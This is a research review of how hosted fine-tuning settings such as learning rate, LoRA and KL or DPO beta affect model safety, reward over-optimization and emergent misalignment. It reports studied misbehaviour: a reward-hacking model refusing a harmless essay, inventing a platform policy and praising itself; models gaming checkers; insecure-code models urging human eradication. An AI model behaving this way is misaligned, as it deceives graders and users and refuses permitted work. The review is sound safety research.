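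Their results on OpenAI's service are more encouraging. After five epochs of training on the same two datasets, GPT-4o mini complied with fewer harmful requests than before. The researchers infer that OpenAI had added safety measures, but they couldn't tell whether it did so during training or when the model answers. This makes it risky to predict a hosted model's behaviour from experiments on open models, even when the settings match.

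In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger damage from much less data. They took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and trained them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the model then gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of the harmful requests, while its accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those that pulled hardest against the safety training, so a customer can't expect to avoid the problem by removing a few odd examples.

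LoRA offered some protection in these small runs, but less as the amount of data grew. This may help explain why two older results differ. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found LoRA worse than full training on Alpaca, with 25.2% of answers highly harmful compared with 16.1%. Later work on Dolly, a dataset less than a third the size of Alpaca, found LoRA much safer than full training. The Alpaca LoRA run also used a higher learning rate and a smaller batch than the full run, so the comparison was not quite fair to LoRA. Since so many vendors train with LoRA, a test that varies only the amount of data would be useful.

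*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harm rises to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005 and suggests a lower rate as a simple remedy. In *AsFT* (2025), two defences that add safety examples to the customer's data work well only within a narrow range of learning rates. Harm climbs quickly outside that range, so a vendor that adds safety data would still have to choose the rate carefully.

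### Can careful settings prevent the damage?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor settings cause much of the damage to safety that other researchers had attributed to fine-tuning itself. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several batches before each update to the model and so works like a larger batch. They gave the slower runs more epochs to check that a model wasn't staying safe simply because it had learned less.

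With the best combination, Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Dolly gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, down from 16.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general instruction-following, rose from 4.46 to 4.89. With Alpaca, the rate of harmful answers fell slightly less, from 18.5% to 8.1%, and the MT-Bench score dropped from 4.98 to 4.67.

They repeated the Dolly comparison on two newer models and added further tests. The "disguised" requests below are jailbreaks, which hide a harmful request inside a story or other cover. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary fine-tuning and the second is for the best settings.

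| Model | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 16.0% → 4.6% | 57.5% → 48.9% | 80.5 → 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% → 13.3% | 83.1% → 66.7% | 88.6 → 80.0 |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% → 18.3% | 80.0% → 65.7% | 82.9 → 77.6 |

Careful settings removed 63% to 79% of the harmful answers to plain requests, a large effect for a change that needs no extra data. They removed only 15% to 20% of the harmful answers to disguised requests. Some of the remaining harmful answers to disguised requests probably have nothing to do with fine-tuning, since untuned models give them too, but the comparison doesn't include untuned models, so it can't show how many.

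The results may also explain the disagreement about epochs. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the model lost its refusals early, and extra epochs didn't restore them. At a lower rate, longer training was associated with less harm (8.6%, compared with 15.6% for shorter training). If so, advice about the number of epochs is of little use unless it also specifies the learning rate.

The headline figure of under 5% warrants caution because it comes from keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same model's answers from 1 to 5, with 1 the safest, the average improved only from 1.59 to 1.34.

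The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. Qi and colleagues had trained Llama-2 on Alpaca with Meta's recommended settings, then run a keyword test on the same public list of harmful requests, AdvBench. They got 5.2%, lower than the 8.1% the later team reached on Alpaca after searching for good settings. The prompts around the requests may have differed, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the later experiment seems to have started from unusually bad settings, which would make the improvement look larger than a customer with sensible defaults could expect.

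The model scored zero on AdvBench before training and 5.2% afterward. On a broader test of 330 instructions, GPT-4 judged 16.1% of the trained model's answers highly harmful, so the low AdvBench score did not show that the model was safe.

Here too, the choice of dataset could matter more than the settings. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 15,000 examples from Orca, a collection of instructions with detailed explanations, and found no harmful answers and a better MT-Bench score than with Dolly. Orca was slightly more similar to an existing safety dataset than Dolly or Alpaca were, but the similarity was so low that they doubt it explains the result. A customer has no obvious way to tell in advance whether a harmless dataset will have an effect like Orca's or like Dolly's.

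### The case for an unavoidable trade-off

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, approach the question mathematically. One of their theorems concerns a model that must stay within a distance ε of its original, aligned weights. They prove that

*safety gap after tuning ≤ safety gap before tuning + L × ε*

The safety gap measures how much worse the model predicts the answers from its alignment training than an ideal model would. L is the maximum rate at which those predictions can worsen near the original weights. A small ε guarantees that little safety is lost, but it gives the model less room to learn the new task. A low learning rate and a short run have a similar effect because they limit how far the weights can move.

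In experiments with Llama-2-7B, keeping the weights close to their original values preserved the earlier training, but the model learned less of the new task than when the researchers mixed alignment data into the fine-tuning data.

The word "fundamental" overstates this result. The theorem limits the damage within a given distance, but it doesn't prove that a model must lose safety in order to learn, because a task might move the weights in a direction that doesn't affect refusals. The experiments also contain no harmful requests. The researchers aligned the model on Orca, a general instruction dataset, and measured how well it still predicted Orca's answers. They showed a trade-off between retaining old training and learning from new training, but refusals might or might not follow the same curve.

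Experiments on model weights suggest that refusals are easier to lose than other abilities. Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights and found a level at which its safety disappeared while its general performance was declining only slowly. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive a model's outputs are to small changes in its weights. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in part of the final layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. The fine-tuned model still showed internal signs of recognising a harmful request, but these were now weaker than its signal to comply. Consistent with this, they also found that beginning the answer with a fixed refusal-style opening could halve the rate of unsafe answers without retraining.

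The damage also builds up unevenly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved in a "danger" direction, which they had found by training a copy on harmful data. Early in the run, the weights moved quickly in that direction, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later, the weights moved more slowly, but the score fell below 1. The researchers compare this to leaving a basin within which a model can move without much harm.

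If refusals do sit in a basin like this, both camps are partly right. With careful settings, a model can learn a task that needs only a small change and lose little of its tendency to refuse. If the task needs a larger change, the model will lose some refusals even with careful settings, unless the training includes something to preserve them. A default learning rate could therefore be safe for one customer's job and unsafe for another's, and the vendor would have to set it without knowing the job in advance.

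The trade-off may also depend on the training method. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a paper from Amazon, argues that safety need not suffer when reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving away from the original model can also limit drift. Nearly all the evidence above comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it is of little use in judging whether SageMaker's effective learning rate of 0.00008 is low enough to preserve refusals.

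### The price of a safer rate

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the settings that were best for safety lowered scores on harmless prompts by five to nine points. These prompts are complicated but innocent requests, and some resemble jailbreaks, so part of the drop may come from models refusing requests they should answer. However, all three models scored higher with these settings on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Llama-2, for example, rose from 32.6 to 37.2.

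The same team found a way to preserve safety with less loss of performance. At every step, their method blends the updated weights with a running average that starts from the original model, which keeps the weights from changing abruptly. Llama-2 trained this way gave harmful answers to 2.5% of plain requests and scored 80.0 on harmless prompts, almost the same score as with ordinary fine-tuning. A stronger version of the blending eliminated harmful answers but lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 3.29.

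The more predictable drawbacks of a lower learning rate are longer training and higher bills. A model trained at a lower rate needs more epochs to learn the same amount, and customers generally pay for each epoch. Finding the right combination of settings takes several runs, which Kim and colleagues themselves describe as inefficient. A customer who lowers the rate without adding epochs may get a model that hasn't learned the task, as largely happened at the lowest rate in Marquardt and Brule's tone-of-voice experiment.

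These results don't show how much performance a typical hosted fine-tuning job would lose. MT-Bench and the harmless prompts measure general helpfulness, while most customers want a model for a narrow task, such as filling in forms correctly or answering in a house style. Dolly and Alpaca don't represent that kind of data well, and training on them seems to make a chat model less capable whatever the settings. Untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 6.27 on the official MT-Bench leaderboard, well above any of the tuned versions here, although the leaderboard used a different judge model.

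## The penalty for moving away from the original model

A low learning rate limits how much a model's weights change. Reinforcement learning and DPO can also limit changes to its answers directly, by penalizing shifts in their probabilities away from those of the original model. A setting called beta controls the strength of this penalty.

### What the penalty does to the answers

RLHF, in its standard form, tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

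*average reward − beta × KL divergence from the reference model*

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO, start from the known formula for the model that does best on this measure:

*new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward ÷ beta) ÷ Z*

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that is larger for answers that score well, and a small beta makes these factors more extreme.

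Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, a good one with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, and a faulty grader scores the bad answer one point higher. With a beta of 1, the bad answer's weight is multiplied by exp(1), or about 2.7, and grows from 0.1 to 0.27. The good answer's weight stays at 0.9, so the bad answer's probability rises to about 0.23. With a beta of 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the bad answer's probability rises to about 0.9996.

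The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. Short runs usually stop well before that, so a beta of 0.1 doesn't guarantee that the bad answer takes over, but the penalty alone wouldn't prevent it.

The effect of a preset beta depends on the reward scale, because only the ratio of the reward gap to beta matters. A gap of ten points with a beta of 1 gives the same 0.9996 as a gap of one point with a beta of 0.1. In a hosted service, the customer sets the reward scale by writing the grader, while the vendor may have chosen beta. A customer who marks answers out of 10 instead of out of 1 makes the same preset ten times weaker, probably without meaning to.

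Some training programs rescale the rewards first. The original version of GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels out the customer's choice of scale. The division also makes the penalty's effect uneven across questions. If four answers out of eight earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the gap between the two rewards after rescaling is 2. If only one answer earns 1, or only one earns 0, the gap is about 3, so the same beta restrains the model less on very hard and very easy questions. Thinking Machines Lab leaves out the division in Tinker because it gives those questions too much influence, so the customer's reward scale still matters there.

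Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes an older remedy. The first project to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller to adjust beta, raising it by up to 2% per step when the model had drifted too far and lowering it when the model had drifted too little. A vendor that preset a drift target this way would not need to know the customer's reward scale. Most recent software has gone back to a fixed beta or dropped the penalty.

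### How DPO builds the penalty in

DPO has no grader, so it is less obvious where a penalty could enter. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula above around to solve for the reward:

*reward = beta × log(new probability ÷ original probability) + a constant*

Every tuned model therefore implies a reward for each answer. They also assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The constant cancels in that difference, which leaves a loss that needs nothing but probabilities:

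*loss = −log σ(beta × margin)*

*margin = log(new ÷ original probability of the better answer) − log(new ÷ original probability of the worse answer)*

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the tuned model is identical to the original, so the margin is 0 and σ gives 0.5.

A lower beta permits more drift because the margin has to be larger to achieve the same loss. Suppose training continues until σ reaches 0.9. The odds of the better answer over the worse one must grow 81-fold with a beta of 0.5 and about 3.5 billion-fold with a beta of 0.1. Small changes to each token's probability can produce the larger increase, since the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, but it is still a much larger departure from the original model.

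At a beta of exactly 0, the margin drops out of the loss, so every model gets the same loss and training has nothing to improve. More generally, beta multiplies the size of each update, so a very small beta makes learning very slow.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a small Qwen model at several values of beta, with the learning rate held fixed, and measured how far it drifted from the original model. In these runs, drift peaked at an intermediate beta, near 0.0028. KL divergence was 0.83 per token at a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. Betas below about 0.0012 fell in a "dead zone", where training never got going and the model hardly moved.

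Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent for the clearest runs. Adam, which rescales each update, obscures part of the effect until beta is very small. The usual advice that a lower beta means more drift should therefore hold at the values most vendors suggest, which are well above the beta where drift peaks.

The experiments also showed that two runs with different betas can have almost the same loss curve even when one model has drifted several times as far from the original as the other. A customer comparing betas would therefore need to see the KL divergence, which Together AI reports for its DPO jobs.

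### The presets

Google Cloud's *Source code for google_cloud_pipeline_components.preview.llm.rlhf.component* (2023) sets the KL coefficient to 0.1 and the reinforcement-learning phase to 1,000 steps by default. If the customer sets the coefficient to 0, the program doesn't load the reference model, which saves the memory a second language model would take up. This gives vendors a reason to prefer zero that is unrelated to how the tuned model behaves.

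Tinker's default penalty is 0.0, although Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind it, warns about reward hacking. The company's tutorial describes 0.01 as light, 0.05 as a "good starting point", and 0.1 or more as strong enough to slow improvement in the reward. Customers who read the tutorial will probably start at 0.05, but those who copy only the required fields will train with no penalty.

The formula gives some idea of the effect of a 0.05 penalty. If the same bad answer, with an original probability of 0.1, earns 0.05 more than the good answer, perhaps because a judge slightly favors its tone, its probability rises only to about 0.23. If it earns a full point more, its probability rises to nearly 1. Penalties of this size can stop a model from optimizing for small differences in score, but they offer little long-run protection against a large loophole in the grader.

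In SageMaker's single-turn product, AWS accepts a penalty coefficient from 0 to 0.1. AWS suggests a learning rate for reinforcement learning but no value for this coefficient. If rewards are 0 and 1 and are not rescaled, even the maximum, 0.1, is the weak setting from the worked example.

Four other reinforcement products list no KL setting: Google's current Gemini service, Amazon's Bedrock, SageMaker's multi-turn product and OpenAI's RFT. Google's *Interface ReinforcementTuningHyperParameters*, which covers the Gemini service, has nine fields, including batch size and the number of answers per prompt, but none for a penalty. It is unclear whether any of the four products applies one.

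AWS does publish a different limit for the multi-turn product. By default, the training objective gives no added benefit for moving a token's probability outside 0.8 to 1.2 times its value before the step. The limit applies to each step rather than the whole run, so fifty 20% increases in a row would multiply a token's probability about 9,000-fold, if it started low enough. Real updates rarely compound like this, but the limit only slows the drift and does not pull the model back towards the original.

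For DPO, Together AI's *Preference fine-tuning* gives a default beta of 0.1 and suggests trying values from 0.05 to 0.9. It also uses 0.1 as its example of a low value that lets the model "update more aggressively", so the default is near the permissive end of the suggested range. Together AI may have chosen 0.1 by convention. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) calls 0.1 the typical default and gives a widely used open-source library as an example.

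Together AI also offers an option that adds a fixed margin to the loss and removes the reference model from it. The sample Python program turns this option on, but the command-line example next to it doesn't. The example a customer copies therefore determines whether training is anchored to the original model, even if the customer never considers the choice.

AWS's *DPO* requires a beta between 0.001 and 0.1. The sample program uses 0.01, a tenth of Together AI's default. The field is named "adam_beta", which is easy to confuse with the Adam optimizer's unrelated beta settings, but its description makes clear that it controls preference training. The lowest permitted value would have fallen inside the dead zone in Kruzhilov's plain-gradient runs.

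OpenAI sets beta automatically by default but accepts any value from 0 to 2. If OpenAI uses the standard loss, a beta of 0 leaves the model untrained, even if the customer chose 0 to get the strongest possible training.

| Product and method | Setting | Default | Accepted or suggested values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, earlier RLHF pipeline | KL coefficient | 0.1 | Not stated |
| Thinking Machines Tinker, RFT | KL coefficient | 0.0 | 0.01 to 0.1 suggested |
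| AWS SageMaker single-turn, RFT | KL coefficient and on-off switch | None; the customer must enter both | 0 to 0.1 accepted |
| AWS SageMaker multi-turn, AWS Bedrock, Google Gemini and OpenAI, RFT | None listed | Unknown | None listed |
| Together AI, DPO | Beta | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.9 suggested |
| AWS SageMaker, DPO | Beta | None; the customer must enter it | 0.001 to 0.1 accepted |
| OpenAI, DPO | Beta | Automatic | 0 to 2 accepted |

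The numbers in the table are not comparable between the two methods, or even between two reinforcement products that scale rewards differently.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

The usual argument for a penalty is that a reward model is only reliable on answers like the ones it was trained on. As the tuned model drifts from the original, it produces answers unlike that training data, and some of them score well for reasons unrelated to quality. Over-optimization is the stage at which the training score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

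Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted, so a large reward model played the part of the humans. It compared pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from its choices, and a language model then trained against one of the smaller models while the large one marked the results. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted

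*true score = d × (a − b × log d)*

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. The true score starts at 0, which represents the untuned model. A little calculus shows that if the curve holds that far, the whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

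In the same experiments, however, the true score at any given amount of drift was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the drift level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings.

If this result holds more widely, a shorter run can partly substitute for a stronger penalty. SageMaker's multi-turn product, which stops after 50 steps by default, might then protect a model about as well as a longer run with a penalty. Gao and colleagues also noticed that the per-step limit built into their training method seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they couldn't explain why. SageMaker's default uses the same kind of limit.

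DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still move too far from the original model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimization curve for methods with a separate reward model also fits DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score.

How much drift is too much also depends on the data. In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and results improved with more comparisons beyond that. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work often took the reward model as given, without examining how much drift its preference data could support. A vendor can see the size of the customer's file, so an automatic beta could take it into account. OpenAI's may already do so, but OpenAI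 hasn't published the rule.

More recent experiments used graders closer to the ones customers use. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models against judge models that gave each answer a mark from 0 to 9. They treated marks from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true standard. When the judges didn't reason before marking, most of the tuned models eventually earned the maximum mark from the judge used in training, while their marks from the larger model fell. Bigger judges only delayed the decline, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

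Training with judges that reasoned before marking produced models that the larger model also rated highly, but one of them earned its ratings by reward hacking. Asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, it refused, invented a platform policy that banned essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. With the same strategy, it won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. These runs used no penalty by default. They also show that reward hacking can make a model refuse harmless requests, which is the opposite of the damage to refusals seen after supervised fine-tuning.

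Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found the familiar pattern in clinical counselling and creative writing, where the reward model's score rose throughout training but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. They had a language model periodically read the training answers and write specific penalties for the bad habits it found. This let training continue for longer and improved the final results. These penalties target the bad habits, whereas a KL penalty discourages any change from the original model, including changes the customer wants.

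The damage can start early in training. In a legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, out of 476 planned steps, while its training score rose by 0.26. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. By the end, the model was citing more authorities, using more legal jargon and writing longer answers.

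The penalty's effect depends on the unit of that figure. If it describes a whole answer, a beta of 0.1 would have deducted less than 0.001 from the score and changed almost nothing. If it is an average per token, an answer of 300 tokens would have lost about 0.2, enough to offset most of the gain. Advice about an acceptable level of drift is ambiguous in the same way if it doesn't specify the unit.

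Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest penalising large gradients instead of drift. They argue that when a model has found a loophole, a small change to its answer would often make the score collapse. Their penalty steers training towards answers whose scores are less sensitive to small changes. It did better than a KL penalty with a reward model, with rule-based mathematics rewards and with a judge model. None of the products in the table lists a setting like this.

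Based on these results, beta is a weaker safeguard than the vendors' descriptions suggest. The penalty can delay reward hacking, which may be enough for a customer doing a short run. There is much less evidence that any value of beta in the usual range prevents hacking in a long run with a poor grader.

### The case for dropping the penalty

In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, and unlike a reward model's score, this check stays accurate however unusual the working is. The penalty then seems to hold back learning, and many developers of reasoning models dropped it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists five training recipes that left the penalty out and still performed well, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO. In a sixth project, Skywork-OR1, the penalty kept the model so close to the reference model that its score on competition mathematics stopped improving. Two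 other recipes kept the penalty and also reported large gains, so it doesn't always seriously limit learning.

Lambert's lecture covers practice up to 2026. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no reference model. Lambert's own team tested a small penalty on TMax, a model that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set it to zero. Tinker's default of 0.0 therefore matches current practice at several laboratories. However, those laboratories can test a model for months and add more safety training afterwards, while a customer usually deploys the model as it comes out of the run.

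Reinforcement learning may also need less restraint than supervised fine-tuning, because the model learns from answers it wrote itself and so tends to stay near its starting point even without a penalty. Lambert cites one experiment in which a model learned to navigate with one set of direction words and then had to use another. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. In another experiment, the KL divergence from the original model on the new task predicted almost perfectly how much the model forgot of its old tasks. Both experiments measured abilities rather than refusals, which a model can lose more easily.

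Experiments that vary only the coefficient give mixed results. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) adjusted the penalty on the more predictable tokens in an answer and reported a coding score of 26.6 with no penalty, 29.4 with a coefficient of 0.001 and 26.2 with 0.005. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared no penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. First-attempt success was similar, but the model trained with the penalty solved far fewer problems when it had 128 attempts at each. This is surprising because one purpose of the penalty is to preserve variety in the model's answers.

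Removing the penalty can also make training collapse. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used rewards based on the model's own certainty instead of a checker, and there a penalty slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it. *ARMOR* (2026) took the best earlier versions of models that had begun to over-optimize and resumed training with penalties of different strengths. Only a penalty strong enough to stop further improvement kept them stable.

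The largest of these coefficients is fifty times the smallest, and the best one depends on the task, the model and which tokens it applies to. A vendor probably can't choose a single number that suits every customer. A default of zero avoids that problem, but it relies on the checker being right.

Checkers are often wrong. The visual-spatial model learned to leave its reasoning section empty and still get the reward for correct formatting. When the researchers added a reward for length, it padded its answers with more empty sections. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model had already learned some wrong answers that its checker accepted. After 320 training answers, the checker's acceptance rate had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of answers that were actually correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened in all five repetitions.

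A KL penalty offers only partial help here. The formula shows that if a correct answer and a wrong one both earn the full reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the original model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point by showing that many different models could earn a perfect score from a pass-or-fail checker, and that the penalty selects the one that keeps the original model's proportions among the answers that pass. If 5% of the original model's accepted answers were wrong, 5% of the ideal penalised model's accepted answers are also wrong. This is no improvement on the original model, but it is better than the result in the previous example.

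Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested what happens when a model is trained only to maximize reward. They used a very small model and 64 multiplication questions so they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each question, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. At the start of training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong.

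When each wrong answer passed on only one question, training reduced that share to 2.5%, because it penalised the same answer on the other 63 questions. When a single wrong answer passed on all 64 questions, the share averaged 16% and ranged from 2% to 56% across runs. Tripling the learning rate in the second case raised the share by about 60 percentage points. The learning rate mattered far more than the debate, which is mostly about beta, suggests.

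This suggests that consistent flaws are the most dangerous for customers. The arithmetic grader that accepts any reply containing the right number would reward listing numbers on every question, while a typing error in one answer key would probably do little harm. The experiment is tiny, and the researchers offer it as a possible explanation for conflicting results in larger models, not as proof. They also found that two repairs to the checker could remove the same number of errors but produce final models whose accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points, so it matters which errors a customer fixes first.

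The argument for a default penalty of zero is strongest for AWS's ready-made checkers, such as the one for school mathematics. It is weaker for a grader that a customer wrote quickly, and weakest for a judge model. Yet Tinker applies the same default of 0.0 to all three. A vendor could instead set the default by grader type, with no penalty for exact checks and a moderate one for judge models. However, evidence from Liu and colleagues suggests that a penalty alone wouldn't stop a model from exploiting a weak judge.

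### Whether safety training survives

Reward hacking occurs within the task the customer is training the model to do. A separate concern is whether the model still refuses harmful requests after training, on topics the grader doesn't cover.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* uses the same formula to argue that reinforcement learning can preserve a model's safety. Reinforcement learning makes answers that succeed at the task more common. If success is statistically independent of safety, training favors safe and unsafe answers equally, and the overall rate of safe answers stays the same whatever the value of beta. A mathematics checker that gives no reward for answers outside mathematics might come close to meeting this condition. A judge that rewards "helpfulness" probably wouldn't, since complying with a harmful request can look helpful.

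The paper also proves a limit on the damage when the condition fails, but the limit is too loose to be useful at common settings. In the worked example above, with a beta of 1, the rate of safe answers can change by at most 44 percentage points. With a beta of 0.1, the limit is 300 percentage points, although a rate cannot change by more than 100.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Six models learned mathematics or coding through reinforcement learning, and on five sets of harmful or sensitive prompts they stayed about as safe as before or became safer. Three of them started from base versions of Qwen, which presumably had little refusal training to lose, so the other three are a better test of whether safety survives. All the tasks had answers that could be checked exactly, which is the most favorable case.

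Plaut's experiments test how DPO affects a model's actions instead of its refusals. The models worked through simulated tasks with tools, such as updating a patient's medication when the request didn't state the new dose. A safe model would ask for the dose instead of guessing. All four models initially acted too hastily, so there was little safe behaviour for later training to erode. Plaut therefore first trained them to be safe, then trained them again on preference pairs chosen only for helpfulness.

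When Plaut trained models on safety first and helpfulness second, they kept an average of 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained on helpfulness alone. When the order was reversed, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived. The safety average was 84% at both betas tested, 0.05 and 0.1. Raising beta had no consistent effect on individual models, as one kept less of its safety training and another kept more.

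Plaut's result weighs against the evidence that ordinary data weakens refusals, but doesn't contradict it. Plaut's safe models had learned to check before acting, in the same kind of task as the later helpfulness training, while a hosted chat model has learned to refuse requests that may look nothing like the customer's data. The experiment covers one benchmark and four fairly small models, and Plaut couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The experiment also doesn't support the idea that halving beta within the usual range reduces safety much. A wider range, such as OpenAI's 0 to 2, might show a larger effect.

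Plaut used the model that entered each training stage as the reference for that stage, so the second round started from a safe model and the penalty helped keep it safe. Customers of hosted services may start DPO from a less safe model, because OpenAI and Together AI both recommend supervised fine-tuning first and then DPO on the result. If the supervised stage has weakened the model's refusals, and the service uses the fine-tuned model as its reference, as Rafailov and colleagues do, then a higher beta will preserve the damage. Tinker's reinforcement-learning recipes let the customer choose the reference model, and the tutorial's example uses the original weights. OpenAI's and Together AI's DPO instructions don't include that option.

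## Broad misbehaviour from narrow data, and training settings that limit it

After fine-tuning, a model can still refuse harmful requests but give alarming answers to harmless ones. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where a model trained on a narrow set of flawed examples starts to misbehave on topics the examples didn't cover.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with a program that contained a security flaw. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) reused the data in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* and describe some of the flaws, such as database queries that an attacker can hijack. The code has no comments that disclose the flaws, and the examples contain no stated wish to harm anyone.

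The tuned model then answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, including what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers met this definition, as did about 50% of those from the later GPT-4.1. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that advocated human eradication and answers that told users to electrocute themselves.

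The 20% figure probably overstates how often a user would see such answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing which ones gave interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on secure answers to the same requests. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated both runs on GPT-4o, 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% of the control's. The insecure-code model also got 63.5% of the questions right on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, while the control got 83.0%. Yet it refused 98.1% of the requests on a standard test of harmful prompts, against 99.0% for the control, so checking refusals alone would not have revealed the misalignment.

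### How much the settings contributed

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, reran the experiment on OpenAI's service with Betley and colleagues' settings of one epoch, a batch size of 4 and a learning-rate multiplier of 2. It is unclear whether Betley and colleagues entered these numbers or left the fields at "auto". OpenAI's automatic rule set the multiplier to 2 for the forum customer with 1,700 examples but to 1 for the weather job, so Betley and colleagues' multiplier of 2 could have been automatic or entered by hand.

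The effect doesn't depend on those particular values. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o with a batch size of 64 and a learning-rate multiplier of 0.2, and it still became broadly misaligned. For 6,000 examples, those settings mean about 94 steps instead of 1,500, each at a tenth of the learning rate if both multipliers apply to the same base. According to Drake and Eberstadt, broad misalignment required about 75% bad examples in code data, but only about 25% in health advice.

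In the original experiment, both copies of GPT-4o were trained with the same settings and differed only in the answers they learned from, so the answers must explain the gap between them. Domingues and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They trained eight open models on thirteen flawed datasets, twelve of which had a matched harmless version, and kept the learning rate, number of epochs and adapter fixed. The harmless versions produced almost no misalignment. The presentation of the data also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that rewriting requests for advice as coding tasks, with the same content, significantly lowered misalignment.

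None of this shows that settings are unimportant. If an experiment holds the learning rate fixed, it can't reveal whether a lower one would have prevented the problem. Costa and Vicente's alignment scores, on a scale where 100 is best, also suggest that training can do some of the damage without any bad examples:

| Model and service | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
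| GPT-4o, OpenAI | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1, OpenAI | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, Tinker | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
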